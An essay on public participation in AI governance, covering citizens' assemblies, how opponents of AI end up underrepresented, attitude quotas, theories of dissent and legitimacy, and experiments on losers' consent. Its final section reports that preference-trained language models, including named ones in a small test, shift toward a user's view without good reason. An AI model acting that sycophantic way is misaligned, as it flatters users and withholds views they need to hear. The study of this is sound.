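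The proposals are mostly about managing AI. They include a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose products cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. Another proposal calls for lasting funding for AI research and names EPFL as one possible recipient. An EPFL professor also gave the opening lecture. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* stresses that neutrality guided the process, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is a good score, but participants would have had difficulty noticing if information had been left out.

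Of the 40 participants, 39 completed the exit questionnaire. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. Some may have learnt that their fears were exaggerated, while others may have come to like AI more because they enjoyed their four days at an AI centre. The average can also rise while a few people become more firmly opposed, so the distribution of answers would show more about opponents than the average does.

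In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on how its local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals "with strong consensus". The report gives no vote shares, does not identify the rejected proposals, and mentions no minority report.

At least 16 proposals failed, and these would be the most useful for an outsider to see. Participants could answer "How should the county use AI?" with "not for deciding who gets housing", so some of the failed proposals may have been refusals of particular uses. If strong consensus meant 80%, or 32 of the 40, a proposal to keep AI out of housing decisions could have failed with 31 supporters, and the public would hear only about the 35 proposals that passed. The organisers could show whether this happened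 by publishing one page with the text of each rejected proposal and its votes.

### How a French convention recorded a principled minority

A French assembly did this on a harder subject. Between December 2022 and April 2023, 184 people chosen by lottery met for 27 days, over nine sessions, in a citizens' convention on the end of life. The prime minister had asked them whether France's rules on end-of-life care suited the situations people face or needed to change.

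For someone who believes that a doctor must never help a patient to die, a discussion of which patients should qualify is much like Emil's questionnaire. The convention voted on whether to open access to assistance in dying before it settled the conditions. About 76% of voters were in favour and about 23% were against. Those in favour then differed over its form. Roughly 40% of voters wanted patients to be able to choose between assisted suicide, where the patient takes the drug, and euthanasia, where someone else gives it. About 28% wanted assisted suicide as the rule and euthanasia as an exception.

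The final report included these shares and explained the minority's reasons at some length. Opponents argued that few people knew the existing law and that doctors did not apply it fully, so France should make it work before replacing it. They wanted palliative care to reach everyone first. They also feared that a right to die would put pressure on old and disabled people, and would change what it means to be a doctor or a nurse.

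At the end, 92% of those voting approved the report. If about the same people took part in both votes, at least 15% of the convention, some two thirds of those who opposed assistance in dying, approved a report that recommended it. They still opposed assistance in dying, but agreed that the report fairly described what everyone thought, including their own objection.

The separation was also useful later, when the government divided the subject into two bills. Deputies who rejected assisted dying on principle could still vote for better palliative care. In May 2025 the National Assembly passed the palliative care bill unanimously and the assisted dying bill by 305 votes to 199.

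Some opponents of assisted dying complained that the convention had leaned towards changing the law from the start. It also had far more time and money than any of the AI assemblies, but recording the opposition took little of either. The Swiss assembly already voted on its proposals, so it could have published the vote counts and given the losing side a page.

### Asking whether, and how fast, to build

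All these AI processes began after someone had already decided to build the technology. Landemore and Tang want the public to have a say earlier. Their essay appeared in September 2026, shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that development should be paced and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to back an international slowdown. But no company wants to slow down alone, and neither does the United States or China.

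Landemore and Tang compare this to a *stag hunt*, which game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a lab gets 4 if both it and its rival go slowly, 3 if it races, and 0 if it goes slowly while the rival races. If it thinks the rival will go slowly with probability p, going slowly is worth 4p on average, which is more than the 3 from racing only if p is above three quarters. The lab would prefer the shared slowdown, but doubt about the rival holds it back.

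The remedy is therefore assurance, which according to the essay needs verification and a witness all sides trust. Evaluators inside the labs could do some of the verification. But if the labs engage them and set the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to believe the evaluators. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of labs and governments.

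Much depends on the payoffs. If a government thinks that winning the race would bring lasting dominance, worth 6 to it instead of 3, it will race even if it is certain that the other side will go slowly, and no witness's reassurance about the other side will change that. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that a short-lived lead is a poor prize if the race could end in disaster for the winner too. The outcome depends mainly on whether the two governments agree, and an assembly could help only by persuading them or their voters.

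The proposal also suits some objectors better than others. Its "stag", or shared goal, is a frontier "paced long enough to make safe", which addresses the concerns of people who think AI is moving too fast or is too risky. To address Emil's objection, an assembly would also need to be able to say "never" or "not for this".

A body of academic work takes his kind of answer seriously. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Eric Baumer and Six Silberman suggested that designers ask three things before building anything. Applied to the chatbot, they are:

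- Could something simpler do as well, such as a visiting scheme?
- Might the chatbot do more harm than the loneliness it is supposed to relieve?
- Does it solve a problem that suits a computer, such as having someone to talk to at three in the morning, in place of the real one, which is that nobody visits?

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin argued in *Informed Refusal* (2016) that institutions have developed elaborate procedures for obtaining consent and should take refusal just as seriously. By this reasoning, a public input process that can record how people want a technology to behave, but not that they oppose it, has not really asked for their permission.

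People usually answer calls to refuse the technology by saying that someone else will build it anyway, probably with less care. This is a reasonable worry for a single company deciding whether to abstain, but a much weaker objection to a law that binds every company in a market. As in the stag hunt, some of those who raise it might gladly stop if the others did.

People may use AI and still oppose it. This weakens another reply to opponents, that widespread use makes it odd to ask whether AI should exist. In the Swiss survey, 87% of respondents had used at least one AI tool and 62% were satisfied with the tools they had used, but nearly 69% considered AI a serious threat to privacy and data security. Using a tool that is already there is often a conditional choice, like Emil's second sentence. A student may wish that nobody in her class had a chatbot and still use one because everybody else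 does.

A better objection is that "should AI exist?" is too broad to answer well. It covers both cancer screening and fake pornography, so a majority for or against would settle little. This is a reason to ask about particular systems. The Irish jurors gave clear answers once they were asked about data centres or mental health services.

Refusing a technology also deprives the people who would have benefited from it. Some lonely people might be glad of the chatbot, and Emil, who has friends, would be denying it to them. A process on whether to sell it should hear from lonely people in particular, who may want it or may agree with him.

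Governments have sometimes asked the public whether to use a technology at all and followed the answer. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, then held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to switch it on. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and the plant never produced nuclear power. The result could be enforced because one plant in one country is easier to control than software that anyone can download.

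Austria would have saved a great deal of money by asking before it built the plant. With a companion chatbot, asking late causes a different problem, because users become attached. When the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role-play in February 2023, many users were distraught. A company that asks Emil's question before the launch doesn't have to weigh his objection against the grief of people who already depend on the product.

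## People who do not take part

Most people who are invited to a public input process don't take part, and their reasons vary widely. For example, a company could ask the public whether anyone should sell a chatbot and still not hear from people who distrust the company and delete the invitation.

Many people do not take part because they lack time or interest. A nurse on night shifts may be unable to give up two weekends, whatever she thinks of AI. Some distrust the sponsor, as Farah does, and might accept the same invitation from a university. Others would join a discussion led by a person but not one run by an AI system. A few boycott the process because they think taking part would support something they reject. Payment and childcare might bring in the nurse, and a different sponsor might bring in Farah, but these changes are unlikely to persuade a boycotter.

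In all four cases the organiser receives no reply. Varying the invitation at random can separate some of the reasons. If half the letters come from the company and half from a university, the difference in acceptance rates shows how many people the company's name puts off.

The number of people who don't take part because they distrust the organiser could be large. In the survey before the Swiss citizens' assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, while 10% had high trust in technology companies and 83% had little or no trust in social media companies. The survey came from a university's AI centre, so people who distrust universities were probably less likely to answer it.

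### From the invitation to the room

The People's Panel on AI, which followed the AI Fringe events in London, began with 4,123 invitations, and 490 people (12%) expressed interest. The organisers selected 12 of them, and 11 took part. In a panel of that size, each member is about 9% of the total, so a quota can represent only fairly large groups.

The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 (2.5% of those invited) said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery, balancing canton, sex, age, education and political orientation. They did not balance for attitude to AI, although the questionnaire had asked about it.

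EPFL AI Center compares respondents, volunteers and assembly members, and describes a "volunteer effect". People with a university-level education made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, and the lottery reduced their share to 38% of the assembly. People who placed themselves well to the right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly. The report does not compare the groups' feelings about AI, but the organisers still could, since the same questionnaire recorded both those feelings and willingness to attend.

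The report suggests that the technical topic discouraged some people who felt unfamiliar with AI. If so, they opted out for much the same reason that the familiarity screen in Anthropic's study excluded others.

### When an AI system runs the discussion

Using AI to run the process could put off the people who are most critical of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this with a preregistered experiment. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan, then in February 2025 surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education.

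Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, chosen at random from a set of 12 that included selecting participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and flagging disruptive behaviour. Three of the six descriptions, also chosen at random, attributed the task to AI, and the other three attributed it to human moderators or translators. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about the quality of deliberation they expected, including whether the process would be fair and whether people like them would be heard.

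| Outcome | Human | AI | Average difference on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part (above the midpoint) | 47.4% | 40.0% | −0.30 |
| Expects good quality (above the midpoint) | 56.9% | 47.5% | −0.29 |

Mentioning AI reduced the share of people willing to take part by about a sixth. The average differences are modest, at 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for quality, but random assignment makes their cause clear. People were especially reluctant to have AI summarise contributions or map arguments, the tasks researchers often recommend it for. They were about as comfortable with AI checking facts as with humans doing so.

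The size of the effect depended on what people already thought of AI. Respondents rated its risks and benefits to society on 7-point scales. Each extra point of perceived risk lowered willingness to join an AI-run session, relative to a human-run one, by 0.13 points, and each extra point of perceived benefit raised it by 0.07. For someone with otherwise average views, the estimated drop in willingness is about 0.56 points if they see AI as two points riskier than average, and 0.04 if they see it as two points less risky. For expected quality, the corresponding changes were −0.14 and +0.10. Attitudes to technology in general made no measurable difference.

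The researchers also asked the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run session to explain why. About 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. A language model sorted these answers into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

### What people say and what they do

Stated willingness is a poor guide to attendance. Nearly half of the German respondents said they were willing to join a human-run session, while 2.5% of the Swiss who received a letter volunteered for the assembly. The countries and formats differ, but most of the gap is probably because the German respondents did not have to give up any time. Income, education and young children had no measurable effect on their willingness. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think this may be because the question was hypothetical, and they suggest sending real invitations and observing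 who accepts.

The experiment also couldn't include people who ignore every survey invitation, because its sample came from people who had agreed to answer surveys for a polling company. Each respondent read about both human and AI facilitators, which may have drawn attention to the contrast between them.

The closest thing to a replication casts doubt on the fall in willingness found in Germany. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about contact from a political campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Each person read about either a human campaigner or a chatbot. People found the chatbot less acceptable, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, but were about equally willing to talk to either. In both countries, a fall in willingness as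 large as Germany's is outside the margin of error.

This is weak evidence against the German result, because talking to a campaigner differs from joining a deliberation. But it does show that people can disapprove of an AI-run format and still be willing to use it. It is now fairly well established that people disapprove of such formats, but not that they would stay away from them.

People who have taken part in AI-mediated discussions tend to rate them well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites a study on Stanford's platform in which participants rated automated moderation as highly as human moderation on several measures. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often said they liked the process and had learned from it. Experience may reassure people, but these ratings do not include anyone who did not take part.

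### How 30% of the public becomes 18% of the room

A small difference in acceptance rates can greatly reduce a group's presence. Suppose opponents of AI make up 30% of the population and accept invitations at a rate of 4%, while everyone else accepts at 8%. The organiser invites 10,000 people:

| | Invited | Acceptance rate | Volunteers | Share of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 18% |
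| Others | 7,000 | 8% | 560 | 82% |

If the organiser draws 40 members at random from these volunteers, about seven will be opponents instead of twelve. Twelve opponents could block a proposal under a rule that requires 75% support, but seven could not. The aggregation rule can be fair to every member and still give opponents less influence than their share of the population would justify.

Only the ratio between the two acceptance rates matters. Sending twice as many letters, or paying enough to double both rates, leaves opponents at 18%.

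Quotas on age, sex and education do little about this, because opponents are underrepresented within each of those groups. Even a quota on a characteristic strongly related to opposition may hardly help. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men oppose AI, the population is split equally between the sexes, and acceptance rates are the same as before. Opponents will be 25% of the women who volunteer and 11% of the men. Filling half the seats with women raises the expected share of opponents only from 17.6% to 18.1%, compared with 30% in the population.

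An organiser can set a quota directly on attitude, reserving 12 of the 40 seats for opponents and drawing them from the 120 who volunteered. Each of those volunteers then has a 10% chance of a seat, compared with 5% for the others. The higher chance offsets opponents' lower rate of volunteering, so everyone invited has the same overall chance of a seat. An invited opponent has a 4% chance of volunteering and then a 10% chance of selection, or 0.4% overall. For everyone else, the chances are 8% and 5%, which also gives 0.4%.

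A related experiment gives some support to attitude quotas. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, simulated panels of 40 drawn from 1,151 British survey respondents. They measured what share of each panel's seats would have to change for its members to match the whole pool on concern about climate change:

| Selection method | Average mismatch |
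|---|---|
| Random draw | 9.4% |
| Quotas on seven demographic characteristics | 9.5% |
| The same, plus party | 9.1% |
| The same, plus party and climate concern | 3.5% |

Party was moderately correlated with climate concern, but adding it reduced the error by less than one seat in seven panels. Everyone in the simulated pool was available, so these errors came from chance. In a real process, a difference in acceptance rates would add further error, consistently in one direction.

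### Attitude quotas in climate assemblies

Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, used an attitude quota. The organisers invited 30,000 households, received more than 1,500 positive replies, and then selected 110 people. Climate Assembly UK's *The Assembly members* lists seven selection criteria: age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, whether people lived in a town or the countryside, and how concerned they were about climate change.

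Climate Assembly UK used an opinion poll to set its target for members' level of concern about climate change. IEMA's *Citizens assemble* reports that three of those selected were "not at all concerned". Climate Assembly UK explains that it used spare places to guard against dropouts, which left people with little or no concern slightly overrepresented, by three members.

The 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit took referendum votes into account when selecting members, for a similar reason. According to an impact case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, Remain voters were slightly more likely than Leave voters to accept the invitation. A lottery balanced only by age and sex could easily have produced a Remain majority, even though the country had voted to leave. The assembly had 25 Leave voters, 22 Remain voters and three people who hadn't voted.

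In 2026 the British government extended the approach to digital ID. Its *People's Panel on Digital ID* describes a panel of up to 120 people selected on "demographic and attitudinal criteria". The government also planned separate meetings for people who couldn't join the panel or wouldn't feel comfortable speaking there. These meetings could reach some people whom no quota can, since a quota only reallocates seats among volunteers.

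### Objections to attitude quotas

Unlike their age group, people's attitudes can change during an assembly. Involve, a British charity that works on public participation, reports that the share of Climate Assembly UK members who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 46% to 56% during the assembly and had reached 74% by September 2022. A quota on attitude only ensures that members start from a fair mix of opinion. Critics could say that the quota was no longer working by the end, but deliberation is supposed to let people change their minds.

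People can also misreport their attitudes to improve their chances of selection. A campaigner who knows that sceptics are scarce could claim to be one. Organisers can make this harder by asking about attitudes before they announce the selection criteria and by mixing the attitude question with several others, though a determined campaigner may still guess the criteria.

Choosing which attitude to base a quota on is harder still. A quota for people who are "concerned about AI" could be filled entirely by people who want slower development, leaving no place for Emil. A quota for people who would ban companion chatbots requires a reliable estimate of how many there are, and polls on AI seldom include that question. The organiser also decides which attitudes count, so a sponsor could choose one that makes the group look balanced while avoiding the disagreement that matters most.

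Some people doubt that matching characteristics of any kind is the right aim. One participant in the British study wanted to know how a representative thinks and decides, not just what opinions they hold. Another complained about choosing representatives by background: "You end up stereotyping to try and get that result, which is grim." This second complaint favours attitude quotas, because the participant wanted someone who shared their views, as many others did. When Kalayci and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary assembly members, sharing a party or a level of climate concern mattered more than sharing any demographic characteristic.

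The second complaint has merit, because a member chosen as an opponent may feel obliged to keep opposing. Organisers can reduce this pressure by not telling members which category they filled.

None of this reassures people who distrust the organisers. The campaign group Net Zero Watch complained that the experts in charge of Climate Assembly UK had drawn almost all the speakers from their own networks, and that most were activists. Three extra seats for unconcerned members do not address that complaint. However, people who are sceptical about the topic can still accept the process. In surveys of the British and Scottish public, Elstub, Carrick and colleagues found that even some people unconcerned about climate change supported using citizens' assemblies to address it.

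Whichever attitude a quota is based on, it can select only from people who volunteered. The 120 opponents who volunteered may differ from the 2,880 who didn't, most obviously in being willing to discuss AI at the organiser's invitation. A quota can therefore fill twelve seats with opponents and still include nobody who rejects the process itself.

### The activist who will not deliberate

In 2009 and 2010 the French government held a national debate on nanotechnology. A Grenoble group called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre urged people not to take part, arguing that "to participate is to accept". Protesters disrupted several of the public meetings, and the organisers abandoned the one in Grenoble. These opponents had time to take part and much to say about the technology, but they thought that the decisions had already been made and that the debate existed to make the public accept them.

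The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known defence of this position in *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001). She staged an argument between two imaginary characters. One is a deliberative democrat, who thinks that citizens should settle their conflicts by giving one another reasons. The other is an activist, who pickets and disrupts meetings instead. Whenever the deliberative democrat offers to make the discussion fairer, the activist finds another reason to stay outside:

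1. Powerful people often deliberate among themselves, so those they exclude have to protest at the door.
2. Opening the door is not enough, because people with more money, education and confidence are still more likely to come and to be heard.
3. Even when everyone can speak, existing institutions and earlier decisions limit the options. Someone who finds all of them unjust would have to help choose one.
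4. Even an open agenda may not help if everyone has absorbed the assumptions of an unequal society. People may then agree freely, as far as they can tell, on something that they would reject if they saw their situation clearly.

Emil could use the third argument against a company that asks only how its chatbot should behave. If he joins, he helps improve a product that he thinks nobody should sell, and the company can cite his participation. If he pickets the launch instead, his reasons still reach the public. Young's activist is therefore willing to give reasons, but not in a setting where he thinks they will be misused.

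Young still valued deliberation, which she had defended at length in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). She thought a just society needed both characters, with the tension between them left unresolved.

An organiser can partly answer the first three of her four arguments with open meetings, payment, quotas and a say over the agenda. The fourth is much harder to answer, because any agreement could mean that people have absorbed the wrong assumptions. That also makes it hard to test, and the activist grew up in the same society and could have absorbed those assumptions too.

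### Mouffe's objection to consensus

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, objects to the goal of deliberation as well as its conditions. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that some political conflicts have no rational solution because people hold values that can't all be satisfied. Any consensus, in her view, reflects the balance of power at the time and excludes somebody. Presenting it as the outcome of reason hides the exclusion and makes it harder to challenge.

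Mouffe's alternative is *agonism*, conflict in which people treat their opponents as adversaries to defeat by democratic means, not as enemies to destroy. She warns that if politics offers people no real alternatives, they will express their anger in other ways, including through extremist movements. On this view, an assembly that asks Agnes and the majority to find wording they can all accept loses something valuable, and should instead set out the two positions clearly and let people argue over them.

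This is an argument for staying in the conflict. In *Agonistics* (2013), Mouffe criticises radicals who want to withdraw from existing institutions and says they should engage with those institutions to change them. She would have little sympathy for Farah's decision to delete the invitation unless Farah pursued the conflict elsewhere.

### How deliberative democrats reply

Many deliberative democrats accept that deliberation often won't produce consensus. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argued in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006) that deliberation should aim for *meta-consensus*, in which people recognise one another's values and beliefs as legitimate or agree on what the options are, while still disagreeing about what to do. Agnes and her opponents would reach it if each side accepted that the other's concern was reasonable. Deliberative polls also avoid pressure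 to agree, because participants give their final answers in private.

In *Agonism as Deliberation* (2007), Andrew Knops used Mouffe's own premises to defend deliberation. Adversaries who respect each other's right to speak must already share some principles, and Mouffe herself says they share a commitment to liberty and equality. Knops argued that she needs to explain how people could reach that agreement without simply imposing it, and that deliberation provides the explanation. This is a good reply to the claim that all consensus is suspect, but it doesn't show that people can agree on anything as specific as how a chatbot should speak.

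Archon Fung replied to the activist's challenge in *Deliberation before the Revolution* (2005). He accepted that people committed to deliberation may sometimes use protest or other pressure in an unjust society. He argued that they should first assume good faith and try persuasion, and depart from deliberation only in proportion to the other side's unwillingness to deliberate. By this standard, an activist who boycotts a company's first consultation without asking about its terms has acted too soon. The boycott would be much easier to justify if the activist had asked the company to allow "nobody should sell this" as an answer and been refused.

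Others broaden the idea of deliberation to include protest. In *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), Jane Mansbridge and colleagues argued that theorists should judge a society's whole system of public discussion rather than each meeting separately. A disruptive protest may be poor deliberation in itself and still improve the system by bringing a neglected argument to public attention. This supports Young's activist, but it is little help to an organiser whose meeting has been disrupted, and the system benefits only if someone listens to the protest.

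People who join a boycott also lose influence over the result. If all 120 of the willing opponents in the example had stayed away, no opponents would have been in the room, and any proposal to limit the chatbot would have depended on people who were happy to see it sold. An organiser can reduce this loss by inviting boycotters to submit a statement of their reasons without taking part, and by publishing it with the results. Some will refuse that too, because they would still be contributing to the company's report. The organiser can then only point readers to what they have published elsewhere.

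## What a result can claim over those who dissented

Suppose the company asks 100 people whether its chatbot for lonely people should be warm or candid. Seventy choose warmth, and the company writes warmth into the model's constitution. The count is enough to support the claim that most participants preferred warmth. The company might also claim that the vote entitles it to go ahead, or that Agnes and the other 29 ought to accept the result. To tell Agnes she ought to accept it, the company needs an argument for why other people's votes should matter to her.

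### The argument from a fair procedure

The usual argument is that a fair procedure gives even the losers a reason to accept its result. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applied this line of thought to AI. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and evidence and argument alone won't bring them to agree. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.
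2. A developer who builds AI on a single moral doctrine therefore imposes it on people who reject it, even if the doctrine happens to be true. With a powerful technology, this could become a form of domination.
3. People are free and equal, so nobody's values start with a better claim to prevail.
4. People who disagree about morality in general can still settle on principles for one subject, such as AI, if they have a fair way of choosing them.
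5. Voting and public discussion offer such a way. Each person has one vote, and more people end up living under rules they have endorsed.
6. Principles chosen like this can have *legitimacy*. People have actively endorsed them, which makes them binding in a way that good arguments alone would not.

Voting is only one of the approaches Gabriel recommends. Developers could also look for principles that different moral traditions already support, such as human rights, or ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel also thinks less powerful systems may not need this kind of legitimacy. A single companion chatbot might count as less powerful, but a model that a billion people use does not.

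Agnes did not endorse warmth, so the sixth step doesn't yet apply to her. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron supplied a further premise in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), arguing that when people need a common decision, majority voting gives each person's view the most weight it can have if everyone's view is to count equally. If Agnes insisted on candour after losing 70 to 30, she would be asking for her vote to count for more than other people's. This gives her a reason to go along with warmth, though not to believe it is the better rule.

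Some philosophers think that a fair vote can't bind the losers without their agreement. A. John Simmons, whom Gabriel cites on legitimacy, argued in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) that a state gains the right to rule a person only through that person's consent, however just the state may be. By this standard, the vote binds the seventy at most. Waldron's premise avoids the problem only where people need a common decision. Drivers need to agree on which side of the road to use, but users of a chatbot with adjustable settings may not need a common decision.

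### Agnes, Dora and Farah

The argument is easiest to make for Agnes, because she accepted the question and the organiser counted her answer. If she knew the aggregation rule and what the company would do with the result, her taking part comes fairly close to consent. Someone who fills in a paid survey has agreed to much less. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the principles most participants chose for Anthropic's public constitution would govern the model in all cases, including for users who disagreed with them.

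Agnes also has less reason to accept the result if she always loses. Suppose the company puts ten questions to a vote and the same thirty people lose every time, so their equal votes never get them the result they want. If each person instead had a separate 30% chance of losing each question, the chance of losing all ten would be about six in a million. A persistent minority therefore needs something besides a vote. For Agnes, exit may be enough if the company lets her switch to a candid setting, unless she is worried about other users. She needs an appeal only if someone miscounted the votes.

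Dora's position is different because a moderator removed her statement, "Warmth and candour don't conflict," as irrelevant. She could vote on warmth and candour but not on her own view, so she didn't have an equal say. She consented to moderation when she joined, as the company might point out, but that consent is weak because she could hardly have known that her answer would count as off-topic. Choosing a different setting doesn't help her either, because every setting treats the two values as opposites.

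Dora needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the original moderator while there is still time to put her statement to a vote. This would take little time. If participants had appealed for a tenth of the roughly 850 statements missing from Anthropic's study, and each review had taken five minutes, the reviews would have taken about seven hours in total. A reviewer who upholds the removal should tell Dora why. Even then, a moderator rather than her fellow participants will have rejected her statement, so Waldron's premise gives her no reason to defer.

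Suppose Farah deleted the invitation because she thinks no company has the right to set these rules, no matter who it consults first. A fairer vote would not answer her objection. If your neighbours hold a fair vote on the colour of your front door, the result gives you no reason to repaint it, because they have no right to decide its colour.

The company can reply that the chatbot is its own product and has to ship with some default, and that nobody is asking Farah to do anything. This is a fairly good defence of going ahead. But it rests on the company's ordinary freedom to design what it sells, which it had before the vote, so the company can't then present the vote as the source of its permission.

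The reply also depends on Farah being able to avoid the product. She can't if her employer adopts it, or if her father starts taking its advice about the family. In those cases she needs a law or a regulator, and an appeal to a body that the company doesn't control. Bachmann and colleagues make a related distinction between collective control of AI and alignment. Collective control also covers which design decisions are open to the public and how people's input influences the outcome.

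A defender of the company could object that Farah never personally consented to parliament either. If authority always required individual consent, hardly any institution would have it. Most people accept a weaker requirement, such as being able to vote their rulers out, but Farah has no vote on who runs the company.

Gabriel's conditions for an ideal process leave Farah's position unresolved. The process should incorporate the reasoned opinions of "all who are willing to cooperate in this venture", and Farah isn't willing. But Gabriel also says that the development of different forms of AI is not inevitable and that technologists have to choose what to build and why, which is close to the question Farah wished someone had asked.

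### An experiment with 181 losers

Whether losers accept a result is a separate question from whether they have a reason to. Political scientists call this acceptance *losers' consent*. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research on deliberation to support the view that people are more willing to accept unfavourable outcomes when they believe the process was fair and inclusive.

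In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which every participant lost the vote. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and aimed for a mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three workplace proposals: using race and gender in hiring decisions, raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

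The researchers randomly assigned whether participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions, and, separately, whether they saw a chart after voting. The chart showed an avatar for each person interviewed, arranged by the level of support for the proposal that a language model had predicted from their interview, and marked the average. Participants who saw the chart had to open the profiles of three people, with low, medium and high support, and could hear them speak.

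| | Saw the chart | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 42 | 48 |
| Gave no interview | 44 | 47 |

Everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote. The researchers had arranged this in advance, and for people who saw the chart they picked a set of profiles whose average matched the announced result. Participants answered questions about the process, mostly on seven-point scales. Among people who had given no interview, the chart had these effects, in standard deviations:

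| Measure | Effect of the chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Says they learned about the topic | +0.93 | Below 0.001 |
| Understands how the decision came about | +0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| Trusts the decision | +0.71 | Below 0.001 |
| Is willing to abide by it | +0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feels their input mattered | +0.29 | 0.06 |
| Change in support for the policies | +0.10 | 0.32 |

The effects on trust and understanding are large. The evidence is weaker for an effect on willingness to abide by the decision, which is the outcome closest to losers' consent. That effect just misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, and the study measured more than a dozen outcomes.

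The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures. It also seems to have reduced the benefit of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among interviewed participants. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested, so losing affected them more. If so, organisers who ask people to explain their views at length and then overrule them should give them more than a tally.

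In 22 follow-up interviews, participants also asked for vote counts, the other side's arguments, a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed, and a chance to amend proposals or vote again. One participant said "That's not a reason" of the explanation that most people had supported the decision.

The proposals had nothing to do with AI values, and nobody had to live with the outcome, so the study can't show whether people would really have complied. The chart also made people trust the decisions more, even though their votes had no effect on those decisions. One person who hadn't seen the chart suspected, in a sense correctly, that the process was "rigged". A company could use a similar display to win trust for something it had already decided. Losers' consent is therefore poor evidence that a process was fair unless outsiders can check the count.

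### What language models leave out of summaries

Participants can't easily check a result they know only from a summary. Organisers with thousands of written comments increasingly use language models to summarise them, and several studies have found that these summaries favour the majority.

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Language models summarised them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to score any summary against any opinion from 0 to 1, then used it to compare 18 language models.

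They then looked at minorities on two of the questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives. They gathered 1,000 new opinions on each and identified minority views in two ways. They asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to find the most unusual opinions, such as an answer about using AI to ferment kombucha.

| How the researchers identified the minority | Gap in score, tariffs | Gap in score, AI |
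|---|---|---|
| People said their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the view unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Summaries generally represented minority opinions less well. When the researchers instead picked opinions at random, in the same proportion as the software had, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority group doesn't explain the result. The gaps are modest but not trivial compared with the 0.07 difference between the best and worst of the 18 models, averaged over all four measures of quality.

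Fewer than a tenth of the people in the two minorities belonged to both. Those who felt unusual often said fairly common things, but with more doubt. For example, they said they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. They resemble survey respondents who say "don't know", and a summary focused on clear positions can easily miss them.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring model, whose scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings. If it fails to recognize unusual opinions in the summaries that include them, it will underrate those summaries. Any short text also has to leave out rare views, so a comparison with human note-takers would show how much of the problem is particular to AI. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Giving them more opinions probably won't help by itself, since scores stopped improving at about 100 opinions.

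### Disagreement inside the conversation

A dissenting view can also be included in the summary but left out of what the model tells people who don't share it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that training on human preferences teaches models to agree with whoever they are talking to. A model might agree with Agnes, who wants candour, and with her neighbour, who wants warmth. Its answers would together reflect the range of public opinion, but neither woman would hear the other's view from it.

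Instead, they want models to mark the limits of any view they express, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for a reason, not because the user is annoyed. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions without giving good reasons.

The company would then train the chatbot to be warm but also to acknowledge, when it matters, that many people would want a franker answer. Agnes would get something from the process even though her rule lost.

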